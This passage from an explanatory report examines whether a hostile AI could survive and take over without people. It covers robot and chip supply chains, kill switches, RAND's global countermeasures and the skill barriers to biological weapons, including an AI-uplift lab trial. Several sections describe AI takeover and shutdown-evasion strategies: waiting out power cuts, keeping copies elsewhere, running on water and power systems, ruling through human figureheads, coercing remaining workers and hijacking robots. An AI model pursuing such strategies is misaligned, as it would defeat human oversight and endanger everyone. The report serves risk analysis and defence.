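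The AI might therefore test its skills first. AI Impacts thinks people would notice this much more easily than they would notice an AI lying about its goals. But if companies put AI in charge of their factories and power stations, it can practise there openly.

The third objection is that the AI could enslave or persuade the experts until it had learned what they know. AI Impacts considers this harder than winning over a small, carefully chosen group, because there are many experts and they live all over the world. It would be easier after a takeover, since the experts would only have to keep doing their jobs.

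Lastly, the AI might not care whether it survived. AI Impacts answers that an AI without long-term goals would also have less reason to seize power and kill people, but admits that some humans commit murder-suicide and that an AI might do something similar. An AI with a badly chosen goal could also do this without wanting to die. For example, an AI told to minimise the global warming that humans cause in future could achieve this by killing everyone, and its own breakdown a week later would not affect the goal.

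The reply to the first objection also assumes that the AI can wait. An AI that expected its developers to shut it down, or a rival AI to overtake it, might accept poor odds of rebuilding because doing nothing would also be dangerous. A reader commented under the post that an AI would obviously need people for some time, and that the interesting question was how long. The reader thought AI Impacts had exaggerated the difficulties because it never tried to solve them from the AI's point of view.

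### Byrnes's two robots

In an online debate, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes tried to show how an AI might keep running without people. He imagined that everyone on Earth dies at once, leaving a single AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann. The AI runs on one chip connected to a solar panel and remotely controls two robots. The robots can start another copy of the AI whenever they salvage another chip and panel, and they can build more robots from scrap for the AI to control.

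Byrnes asked what would break within weeks or months. Solar cells can work for 30 years, and he expected GPUs to last for decades if the AI kept them cool and free of dust. Houses and data centres would contain hundreds of millions of usable chips. Robots could repair each other, and students have already built remotely controlled robots that can vacuum and cook a meal, for about $20,000. He granted that the AI would need a long time to make its own chips, but said it would have no deadline.

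He also argued that the AI would not have to rebuild the chip industry in its present form, which companies have designed to keep costs down. It could draw circuits with beams of electrons, using machines that are much easier to build than those in a modern chip factory. These machines are so slow that no company would want to fill a warehouse with millions of them, but an AI with no competitors could.

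His critics reply that robots and solar equipment depend on a vast industry for parts, and that the grid would collapse within days. They expect rebuilding to take much longer than a few weeks, because it requires experiments and transport as well as intelligence. One critic thought such an AI might need at least 300 to 3,000 years before it could sustain robot production, because it would have so little computing power. Part of the dispute arose because this critic had assumed an AI that drew its power from the grid. When Byrnes explained that his did not, the critic agreed that it could rebuild, though slowly and painfully.

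Their remaining disagreement is largely about how much computing power a dangerous AI would need. Byrnes assumes one chip is enough for a human-level mind. An H100 uses more power than a typical household solar panel produces even at noon, and today's largest models each run on several such chips. If the AI needed a thousand of them, it would also need a solar farm, a network and a cooling system from the first day, and two robots could not maintain all that. Also, if one robot broke in a way the other could not repair, the AI might never build a third.

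An AI that had prepared would start with far more. When it killed everyone, it would need only enough chips, panels and spare parts to last until it could build a working chip factory. Suppose it inherited a million chips and needed 100,000. At a loss of 9 per cent a year, it would have about 24 years before it ran short. At 5 per cent a month, the upper figure for IBM's machines, it would have less than four years. Timothy B. Lee guesses that restarting chip production would take decades. If so, an AI that worked no faster than people might run out of time even at the lower rate of loss, while one that worked ten times faster could have years to spare.

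The AI's need for upkeep can save people only by deterring the AI from killing them, since nothing that happens to it afterward would help them.

### Cutting off the power

People could also use an AI's needs against it by cutting its electricity or refusing to service its machines. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* describes kill switches as "democratic leverage". The paper imagines confronting a network of AI agents that has fled its developers because it thinks designing its own successor would be too risky.

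Cutting the power is the fastest way to stop an AI, and grid operators already know how to disconnect customers. They had to do so in Texas in February 2021, when a winter storm increased demand and froze equipment at power stations (Crump, 2022, *How Long Would Society Last During a Total Grid Collapse*). Someone would also have to stop a data centre's backup generators or wait for their fuel to run out.

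Withdrawing maintenance is much slower. If every technician walked out and chips failed at 9 per cent a year, the data centre would lose less than 1 per cent of its chips in the first month. Refusing to supply new chips would stop the AI from expanding but would not affect the machines already running. Refusals like these might restrain an AI whose plans depended on years of growth, but would be little use in an emergency.

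According to Sienicki and Sienicki, an off switch works only if people recognise the danger in time, trace it to machines they can reach and stop those machines without causing something worse. This is realistic for one model in a known building, but much harder when copies are running in several countries or when other people and programs have already acted on the AI's output. Cutting the power does not erase the model either, because its file stays on the disks and will run again when someone restores the electricity.

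### RAND's global options

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers what the United States could do about an AI that had spread around the world and posed an imminent threat of catastrophe. He assumes that such an AI might survive without human maintainers, in which case a strike by technicians would achieve nothing. He limits the study to measures that could have global reach and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice, so he excludes cutting power to data centres as too local.

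One option is to create an electromagnetic pulse by detonating nuclear warheads in space. Buildings weaken the pulse, and a windowless one with metal siding cuts the field inside to a tenth of its strength outside. Each warhead's strongest effects cover roughly 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that 50 to 100 detonations would be needed to cover the mainland United States, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Other nuclear powers could mistake the detonations for the start of a war and retaliate. The pulses could also destroy the power and communications that people would need to keep fighting the AI, which could recover if it had shielded robots or backup copies.

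The second option is to shut down the internet so that the AI could not spread or coordinate its copies. The most practical target might be the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers are headquartered in the United States. But other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the network would be even harder, because it has more than 1,500 exchange points where networks meet and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer thinks that disabling the 10 or 20 busiest exchanges and key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but this would not remove the AI from the machines it was already running on.

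The third option is to use other software against the rogue AI. Vermeer's "digital vermin" would copy themselves everywhere and use up the computing power it needed. A "hunter/killer" AI would find and delete its copies. Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than the other options, but highly speculative. Restrictions strong enough to keep a hunter under control might also make it too weak to defeat the rogue AI. The hunter's main advantage would be that people could give it whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power.

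He concludes that none of the three is likely to work reliably, and that governments should focus on prevention and agree their plans with other countries before a crisis. He is more positive about ordinary power cuts, where possible. He writes that if authorities know which machines the AI is using, cutting the electricity to a group of data centres or a region would probably be better than an electromagnetic pulse.

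### The cost of switching off

A regional power cut affects everyone in the region, not just the services running in one data centre. National Geographic reports that San Diego's sewage pumps backed up after less than 12 hours without power in the Southern California blackout. An electricity researcher quoted in the article considers the loss of drinking water the most immediate threat to life. Restoring power can also take a long time because, as *The consequences of large scale blackouts* explains, coordinating the recovery requires communications that depend on the grid.

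A long blackout would harm people before it harmed the AI. People need water within days, while a model can stay intact on an unpowered disk for years. An AI with a copy outside the affected region, or with its own solar supply, could wait for the government to restore power. It would be safer still if it ran on the machines that supplied people with water and power, which the players in Smith and colleagues' exercise worried about unplugging.

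Growing reliance on AI could make it dangerous to cut off even a single data centre. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organisation may have the legal right and the physical means to switch off an AI but still find it very hard to do so, because it has no other way to carry on its work. If AI systems ran a city's pumps, deliveries and hospital records, losing them could do much of the harm of a blackout. The people in charge would have to weigh certain damage now against a danger they might not be able to prove.

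Sienicki and Sienicki's remedy is to keep independent backup systems, staff who can still do the work, and tested procedures for switching over. All of these cost money even in years when nothing goes wrong. A water company would have to keep paying and training operators to run pumps that its AI could run without them, and a competitor that dismissed its operators would have lower costs.

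## How soon machines could replace those people

A water company can dismiss its pump operators only when machines can do all their work, including the repairs. Forecasts differ by decades on when machines could do every job that keeps AI running.

### Cotra's forecast

In January 2026 Cotra defined self-sufficient AI in more detail, as a population of AI systems together with their chips, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and the robots that build and maintain that industry. Such a population could keep copying itself if every human suddenly died. She thinks one might exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten. If a plague killed everyone in early 2036, she writes, the AI systems could probably keep growing and evolving for centuries.

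This standard is demanding because the population has to grow as well as keep itself running. The AI systems could fit some extra copies on the same hardware by compressing themselves, but after that they would need new chips, buildings and power supplies. Eventually they would have to find substitutes for materials that ran out. Cotra says today's systems clearly cannot do all this.

Cotra explains her reasoning in a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She measures how automated an industry is by what would happen if all the people left it. At present, output in every major industry would fall to zero. An industry reaches "adequacy" when machines alone could produce something, however little. It reaches "parity" when losing the machines would slow it more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when output would rise without people. Cotra thinks AI research is very close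 to adequacy and could go from there to supremacy in about three years. The resulting systems would learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need. Replacing people in mines, chip factories and power stations would then mainly require making and installing enough robots.

Self-sufficient AI corresponds roughly to adequacy in producing AI, which covers every step from mining raw materials to running data centres. Each stage in Cotra's sequence depends on the one before, so a delay in automating research would delay the later stages.

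Cotra adds two caveats to her forecast. First, someone has to put capable machines to work. If people were still building and maintaining the power stations when they died, an AI that knew how to do the job might not be able to make the robots it needed in time. Second, she thinks AI systems could take over the world while still relying on people for key physical tasks, and could manipulate or coerce people into building the equipment they lacked. She therefore warns against waiting for self-sufficient AI before introducing safety measures.

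### Lee's forecast

In their debate in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and Lee gave very different dates for self-sufficient AI. Lee put the chance of it arriving within 20 years at under 10 per cent. His median forecast was 50 years, and he thought there was a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it would never happen.

Lee's main reason is that machines in the physical world have repeatedly spread more slowly than he expected. Six years earlier, he watched Starship's small wheeled robots deliver lunches on a university campus and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though they needed no major hardware breakthrough. He also recalls that the software of Waymo, the driverless taxi company, handled 99 per cent of cases correctly ten years ago, but it was very hard to predict how long reaching 99.99 per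 cent would take. Lee expects that producing 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired robots will take another 10 to 20 years after someone builds one with all the relevant human abilities.

Both examples involve machines that travel on public streets. The owner of a mine or a chip factory can rearrange the site to suit a machine and keep pedestrians out, so automation there could go faster. But the whole supply chain includes power lines, crawl spaces and remote roads, which are more like Lee's examples.

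### Hands and brains

Cotra and Lee disagree about why humanoid robots are not yet very useful. Lee emphasises the difficulty of matching the human hand, which has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it. Cotra thinks the robots' software is the bigger obstacle. If she is right, progress could be sudden, because a company can copy better software to every compatible robot it has already built.

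Tesla has had trouble with both. By October 2025 the company had halted production of its humanoid robot, Optimus, and accumulated bodies without hands or forearms, as Kundu (2025) reported in *Tesla temporarily halts mass production of Optimus robots citing design challenges*. By September 2026 it could make hundreds of robots a week and regarded their brains as the bottleneck, according to Infobae's *Tesla está cerca de producir 1.000 Optimus por semana* (2026). Training the robots for even fairly basic new tasks could take days. Each hand still needed more than 100 parts. The hands' touch sensors wore out, so Tesla was considering a glove with replaceable sensors.

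Evidence from other companies suggests that robots are worst at coping with change. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a study for the research institute Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) rated the best autonomous robot of any shape for each of 14 tasks, based on its reliability, speed, cost and ability to handle new objects and places. They excluded robots that follow a fixed script or that a person steers remotely.

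| Stage reached by early 2026 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Early research | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in the laboratory | Connecting cables inside a computer; inserting small objects such as keys; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
| Validated in the laboratory | Sorting packages on a conveyor belt; folding laundry; tidying a bedroom |
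| Pilot use | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
| Commercial use | Picking varied items in a warehouse; navigating underwater |

The cable task is the closest to a data-centre technician's job, and no robot had attempted all of it. The battery maker CATL claimed that its humanoids inserted connectors into battery packs at human speed with 99 per cent reliability, but the inside of a computer case is cramped and hard for a robot to see. Physical Intelligence showed a robot taking about five times as long as a person to unlock a door with a key, but did not show that it could open any other door. Rivière and Denain conclude that the main bottleneck is coping with unfamiliar objects, places and tasks, and that low speed matters less because a robot can work 20 hours a day.

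Small error rates add up in a long job. If a repair takes 20 actions and a robot gets each one right 95 per cent of the time, with no chance to correct mistakes, it will finish only 36 per cent of its repairs (0.95²⁰). If it gets each action right 99.9 per cent of the time, it will finish 98 per cent.

General AI models might help by checking a robot's decisions. Anthropic tested language models as supervisors of software that turns camera images and instructions into movements of a robot arm. Newer models were better at recognising when a movement would fail. The combination still did worse overall than the software alone, but the strongest models improved results on tasks the software could not do by itself. This gives some support to Cotra's view that smarter AI will make existing robot bodies more useful, though the gain so far is modest.

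More capable AI could also make up for robots' crude hands. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with such hands could do most tasks if people redesigned the world's machines to have bigger knobs.

### Robots that can repair robots

A person can work for decades, and a cut finger heals by itself. Lee suggests that a robot would not be worth buying if its elbow motor wore out after a week and it had to go back to the factory. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, also said it made no sense to sell a robot that broke down after a few weeks when he discussed the company's results in October 2026, according to Playtech's *Elon Musk recunoaște că robotul Tesla Optimus are încă probleme serioase*. He expected the first deliveries to outside customers near the end of 2027.

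An AI with no customers could tolerate worse robots, but only up to a point. If a robot works W hours between breakdowns, and each repair takes R hours of other robots' labour, including the labour of making the parts, then the share of the fleet's work that goes into repairs is

R ÷ W.

A robot that works 20 hours a day and breaks down once a week does 140 hours of work between breakdowns. If each repair takes 14 hours of robot work, repairs use up a tenth of the fleet's work. If each takes more than 140 hours, the robots cannot keep themselves running, however many there are. People now do most of these repairs, so nobody knows how many hours each repair would take a fleet without them.

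### What chip workers know

Lee's other doubt is about tacit knowledge in chip factories, which he thinks might take decades to recover if the workers vanished. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI systems on much of this knowledge, because automating the work is profitable. She adds that a more capable AI could read the textbooks, do an unfamiliar job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

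Lee questions how much money a chip factory would make by replacing its staff. He suspects that most of the routine work is already automated and that the remaining people fix machines when something unusual happens, so replacing them would save their salaries but might not produce many more chips. The debate's moderator, Clara Collier, answered that a shortage of trained workers is one of the problems whenever anyone tries to build chip factories in the United States. Cotra added that AI companies already want more chips than they can readily get from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of them.

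Lee admits he does not know the industry well enough to hold a strong view, and Cotra would like someone to find out how automated TSMC's factories are. Both forecasts therefore involve guesswork about the hardest part of the supply chain. One robot maker, AgiBot, plans to move its humanoids into the packaging and testing of chips, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). Packaging and testing come after the delicate process of etching the circuits, so success there would not show that robots could take over the etching.

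### How many people an AI would still need

Lee expects machines to take over 95 to 99 per cent of the work in many jobs, with people doing the rest. A robot bolted to a factory floor is cheaper and more durable than a humanoid, and may need a person only to put a box of parts beside it. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over the remaining tasks at around the same time, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing together.

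For an AI that wants power over living people, how many workers it still needs matters more than when it will need none. Cotra guesses that keeping today's AI systems running takes tens of millions of people. No government or gang could easily force that many to work, and a strike by even a fraction of them would seriously disrupt those systems. If the number fell to a few thousand, an AI might be able to coerce them or find enough willing helpers.

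Suppose 30 million people are needed now. If that number fell in proportion to the work machines took over, 300,000 people would be enough after 99 per cent automation, and 3,000 after 99.99 per cent. Lee thinks this arithmetic is too simple, because the remaining tasks are scattered around the world. If an AI needs material from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine. With 50,000 essential sites and four workers at each to cover the shifts, the AI would need 200,000 people, however little work each of them did.

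The protection also depends on how much skill the work requires. Cotra asked Lee to imagine an AI directing unskilled workers through cameras and earpieces. Lee agreed that an AI could run a whole society this way, a decade or more before robots could do everything, if enough people were willing to do the work. He thought it would need tens of millions of them, not a thousand. But workers who need no training are easy to replace, so a refusal by a few of them would achieve much less than a refusal by the only people who understood a machine.

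Cotra wants researchers to map the whole supply chain and track how many people could die without affecting the AI systems. Until someone does this, her estimate that the systems need tens of millions of people remains a guess, and governments would have no clear warning as that number fell.

### How quickly factories could make the robots

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, April 2026) estimates how fast robot output could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. The estimate starts from production in 2025 and its trend since 2022.

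| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Time for output to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | About 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged | About 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arm | About 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Wheeled, mostly vacuum cleaners | About 33 million | About 3½ years |
| Drone | About 16 million | About 2¾ years |

They warn against drawing strong conclusions from the humanoid trend, because it began with very few robots and most buyers wanted them for research or marketing. So they also looked at earlier surges in demand. American output of fighter planes, for example, grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. In the cases they considered most comparable, a surge multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2.

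The time and labor needed to build and staff factories could hold back production of humanoid robots. A new factory would take an estimated six to nine months to build in China if money were no object, and two years or more in most Western countries. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with roughly 40,000 people to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

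The scarcest robot parts are precision reducers, gears that turn a motor's speed into the force needed to move a limb. The world makes about 3 million of one type a year and about 2 million of another. A humanoid in Denain and Rivière's model uses six of the first and four of the second, so there are enough of each for 500,000 robots a year. Hands with many joints would need more gears. But Denain and Rivière expect suppliers to expand, since reducers are far easier to make than chips.

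If the surge in demand came at the end of 2027, they think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible and think more than 15 million would take unusual luck. These estimates leave out robots that build other robots and assume ordinary human managers are in charge, so a very capable AI might do better.

Production has kept rising rapidly since their study. Counterpoint Research (2026), a market research firm, counted more than 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. It counted at least 16,000 more between July and September, bringing the nine-month total to over 38,000, according to ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026). Smart Analytics Global, a rival firm, counted 19,100 in the first half, according to WAM's *China humanoid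 makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026).

Few of these robots are replacing the people whom AI depends on. Counterpoint Research found that over 60 per cent of the first-half shipments were for entertainment, research or collecting training data, 13 per cent for manufacturing and 5 per cent for warehouses and logistics. The last two shares amount to about 4,000 robots worldwide. Smart Analytics Global puts the combined share of industrial and commercial uses at more than 70 per cent, but a robot that greets visitors in a theme park could count as commercial. ITHome reports that most of the growth from July to September came from robots that serve the public, while factory and warehouse projects were still proofs of concept.

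### From 64,000 a year to 100 million robots

Shipments of 16,000 in three months amount to 64,000 a year. Lee mentioned 100 million to a billion robots as the number needed to replace people. If P is the number of robots made per year now, D the doubling time in years and S the total needed, then the time in years to make them all is

t = D × log₂(1 + 0.693 × S ÷ (P × D)).

The logarithm gives the number of doublings, and the 0.693 allows for the robots made along the way. For 100 million robots and a doubling time of one year, the expression in brackets is about 1,084, which is just over ten doublings, so making them would take about ten years.

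| Output doubles every | 100 million robots | 1 billion robots |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5½ years | 7 years |
| 12 months | 10 years | 13 years |
| 16 months | 13 years | 17 years |
| 24 months | 18 years | 25 years |

The recent trend is a doubling every six months, but Smart Analytics Global's forecasts of 60,000 humanoids in 2026 and half a million in 2030 imply a doubling about every 16 months. IDC (2026), another research firm, expects slightly more than half a million in 2030. With a doubling every year, the robots would arrive around Cotra's ten-year mark, and with one every two years, close to the 20 years that Lee considers the earliest plausible date.

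Robot production cannot double forever, and three doublings from today's rate would use all the reducers the world now makes. The calculation also leaves out robots that wear out. If each lasted five years, a fleet of 100 million would need 20 million replacements a year. Most importantly, the calculation does not account for what the robots can do, and 100 million of today's humanoids could not run a chip factory.

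Tesla's plans for its Optimus robot are a useful test of how far announcements can be trusted. In October 2026 it started making Optimus on a production line in California, and Musk aims to reach 20,000 a week by the end of 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026). That is over a million a year, double the number of robots that the world's current supply of reducers would allow by Denain and Rivière's estimate. Kundu reported that in 2025 Tesla planned to make at least 5,000, then cut the target to 2,000 before stopping production.

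### Specialised machines

An AI would not need humanoids for every job. Rivière and Denain report that thousands of driverless trucks already haul ore at remote mines, and that drones inspect boilers and mine shafts. A fixed arm called Vulcan picks items in Amazon's warehouses at nearly human speed. Machines like these could greatly reduce the number of people an AI needed, even if nobody made a good robotic hand.

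Specialised machines may still need people to cover the gaps between them. Vulcan needs human help with items it cannot handle. Stretch, a robot that unloads heavy boxes on its own, needs an employee to bring it to the right place. Someone could design a site without these gaps, but every mine, factory and power station in the chain would have to be designed this way, and repairing unexpected faults would still take something versatile. Lee therefore sees humanoids as the main warning sign. If robotics advanced quickly but few humanoids appeared, he would take that as evidence that people were still essential.

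### Engineered biological machinery

Cotra thinks AI might skip the robots. Very intelligent systems could direct people and ordinary robots in laboratory research, and develop tiny, partly biological machines that can copy themselves. Cotra imagines that AI might eventually run inside something like bacteria, which could multiply within hours using common elements like carbon and oxygen. Such a system would not need the existing chip industry or its thousands of specialists.

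Yudkowsky's scenario of molecular factories made from mail-order proteins is a faster version of this. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* points out that the scenario requires both superintelligence and nanotechnology, and that many people think both are unlikely. The post also considers living organisms that an AI programs to do physical tasks. These would be less speculative, but they could not run the AI's computations, so the AI would still need chips and electricity.

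Lee also does not rule out an AI replacing people with a completely different technology. He expects that a clever enough AI would find some way, but thinks developing the technology might take decades. Anyone tracking progress by counting humanoid robots would get no warning of it.

### The incentive to remove people

Companies have commercial reasons to automate, whether or not any AI is hostile. Cotra expects AI developers, chip factories and the makers of their equipment to race to replace people with machines as soon as the machines can do the work, because production would be faster and cheaper. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical obstacles would delay this by more than a couple of years within the AI industry, which is not heavily regulated and is keen on new technology. If a supplier were slow to automate, an AI company could take over that part of the work.

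*Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* describes a further incentive, which the researchers Davidson and Hadshar call the "industrial explosion". If robots could replace most skilled workers, automated factories could build more factories, and a shortage of labour would no longer hold back growth. A country that refused to take part would risk falling behind its rivals economically and militarily.

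Selling robots could also help to improve them, because robots at work supply training data. The same post cites Epoch AI's finding that developers put only about 1 per cent as much computing power into the largest models for handling objects as into leading models in other fields, and suggests that a lack of data is limiting these models. Tesla intends to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots for intensive training, according to Playtech.

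The profit incentive to automate has limits, since a machine can work well and still earn too little to spread quickly, as Lee's delivery robots show. The incentive is also weaker for the last jobs in the chain, because a company that has automated 99 per cent of a mine may see no profit in spending heavily to replace the few workers left.

### Whether anyone would notice

*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that if an AI built ordinary robots to replace people, others would see them and attack before it finished. The robot economy would have to grow to about the size of today's world economy, and chip factories would be the hardest part to build. The post proposes an alternative in which an AI first takes control of one country through human figureheads, then spends perhaps a year building underground while sabotaging its rivals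 abroad. It says that hiding so much would be difficult.

Visibility protects well against a secret robot army, as Lee argued with his example of a factory on a Pacific island, but much less well against a build-up that people want. Market analysts publish the number of humanoids every quarter, and Musk announces his production targets to investors. Nobody bombs these factories, because the robots are products and their owners expect to control them. A hostile AI could wait while companies built the robots, which would look like ordinary products until it used them.

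### Robots already in use

An AI would not need its own robots if it could take over other people's. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, RAND, 2025) warns that this might happen, and points out that one security flaw shared by many robots could expose all of them at once. It compares hijacked robots to insiders, since their owners have already let them into their homes, factories and ports.

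In their worst case, robots, driverless vehicles and drones attack the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach by carrying explosives to hundreds of oil and gas tanks. Other vehicles block the roads and railways so that help cannot arrive. About a million people live or work in the area, and the ports handle a third of US container shipping. If robots had taken over much of the repair work by then, too few trained people might also be left to restore services.

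The more a robot can do, the more dangerous it is if hacked. A hacked vacuum cleaner can cause little harm, while a hacked humanoid could use most of the tools that a person can. Vermeer and colleagues therefore prefer specialised robots, but humanoids are worth buying because they are versatile.

Hijacking robots would help an AI much more with a sudden attack than with sustaining itself. The best four-legged robots run for only about two hours on a battery, according to Rivière and Denain, and people still repair and replace them. An AI that seized every robot on Earth today could quickly do a great deal of damage, but it would still need people to keep its power stations running afterwards.

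## Laboratory skill as a barrier to biological weapons

An AI trying to start a pandemic would need someone to do the laboratory work, as RAND assumed in its pathogen scenario. Even a willing helper with good instructions might fail, because living organisms are hard to work with and much of the skill is tacit. Some researchers consider this difficulty the main obstacle to biological weapons. Others think that AI and commercial laboratory services are reducing it.

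### From a design to a weapon

To turn a design for a pathogen, an organism that causes disease, into a weapon, someone has to make the living organism, grow enough of it, keep it stable, test it and find a way to spread it. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* points out that each stage takes different skills, and that contamination or a change in conditions can ruin the material. Some agents in both the American and Soviet weapons programmes failed partway through these stages.

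When every step has to work, modest odds at each one make overall success unlikely. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, gives the example of seven steps with a 50 per cent chance each, which leaves a chance of less than 1 per cent of completing them all (0.5⁷). But this assumes only one attempt per step. Three attempts at each would raise the chance of getting through a step to 87.5 per cent, and the chance of completing all seven to 39 per cent (0.875⁷). Nobody knows the real odds, and repeated attempts may all fail for the same reason. Still, a group with time to retry undetected faces a much lower barrier.

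### The Soviet and American programmes

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists. In one case, a Soviet institute in Russia designed an anthrax weapon and sent protocols and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The factory took five years to produce it. The staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until a team from the institute came to work beside them, and adapting the process to the site took another three years of experiments.

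The Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons* describes Vector, a Soviet facility that recruited leading virologists. Experienced weapons scientists trained them, but they still took about five years to learn weapons work. American scientists, who had started with nobody to teach them, told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that they had needed about two decades.

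She distinguishes personal knowledge, which one person builds up through practice, from communal knowledge, which a team develops together and no member fully possesses. Both are hard to transfer from one place to another. In the interview she describes a Belgian researcher who spent a year in a New York laboratory learning to make a cell extract. He succeeded there but failed at home, perhaps because the water was different. Skill with one organism also helps little with another, so a group that switches organisms after a failure has to start again.

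Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* that secrecy makes biological weapons harder to develop because it restricts the flow of knowledge that weapons programmes depend on. Managers who fear detection keep their staff apart, so staff cannot learn from each other's mistakes.

Nuclear weapons have a more tangible barrier because a bomb needs fissile material, which is scarce and requires specialised plants to produce. The materials and equipment for biological work have civilian uses, and companies sell them openly. In Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account, the protection against biological weapons therefore lies mainly in people's skills, which governments cannot physically secure.

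### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to weaponise anthrax and to make a bacterial toxin. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, calls its biological weapons programme the most extensive yet discovered outside a government. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), the cult had enormous resources and expertise, but its biological weapons appear to have caused no casualties.

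The cult Aum Shinrikyo failed with biological weapons but succeeded with chemical ones. In 1995 it released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 6,000, according to Fox News' *Study*. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led a study of the cult, explained the difference in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). He said that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", while a trained chemist can follow a recipe.

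Aum's failure with biological weapons is weaker evidence for the skill barrier than it first appears. The Bulletin attributes the failure to some combination of delusion, a short attention span, bumbling and possible sabotage. A capable AI directing the work might be free of the first three faults. If there was sabotage, someone in the cult protected the public by refusing to cooperate, which isn't evidence that the biology was too difficult. The cult also kept going after repeated failures, and Danzig's team thought persistence was the key to its success with sarin. With more time, it might have got further with biology too.

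### Modern tools and services

These programmes all began before today's AI and commercial services existed. Customers can now buy synthetic DNA and pay others to do parts of the laboratory work, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation. Revill and Jefferson argue that better communications technology has partly eroded the barrier posed by tacit knowledge. For example, a beginner who once needed to be taught a technique in person can now watch a film of it.

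Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, warn that safety assessments may create a false sense of security if they treat tacit knowledge as a barrier. They argue that words can convey much of what a technical project needs. Their examples include a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive, although under Danzig's distinction a chemical example is weaker evidence about biology. They also report that three AI models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on recovering a live virus. This is good evidence that a model can supply instructions, but it doesn't show that a beginner could carry them out.

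Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that people have made similar predictions about each new technology since the 1980s. She argues that a user without the right background cannot tell when an AI's advice is wrong, and that even correct advice has to be adapted to local conditions. But even if earlier predictions were false alarms, only a trial can show what a tool that answers questions during an experiment will do.

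### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The trial measured uplift, meaning how much AI help raises a person's chance of completing a dangerous task compared with other sources of help. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had minimal laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on tasks that modelled the production of a harmless virus from its genetic sequence.

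The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet as well as the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' safety filters were off. Participants received safety training and a four-hour introduction to AI models, but nobody taught them the laboratory work. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

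The main measure was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI and five without it completed the sequence. Both groups did far worse than expected.

| Share completing the core sequence | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by specialists and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
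| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

With only nine successes in total, a difference of one person means very little. The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI doubled the odds of success, raising the completion rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent, a trial of this size would detect the improvement only about 36 per cent of the time. The result is good evidence against the huge benefit that the researchers had planned for, but poor evidence against a moderate one.

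The researchers later combined the results of all five tasks, including a basic measuring exercise and a final analysis, to get more from the data. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The upper limit matches the earlier one by coincidence. AI may have given no benefit, but under their model the probability of some benefit was 85.5 per cent.

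The AI group also got further before failing, and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group had more trouble assembling DNA, because the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials.

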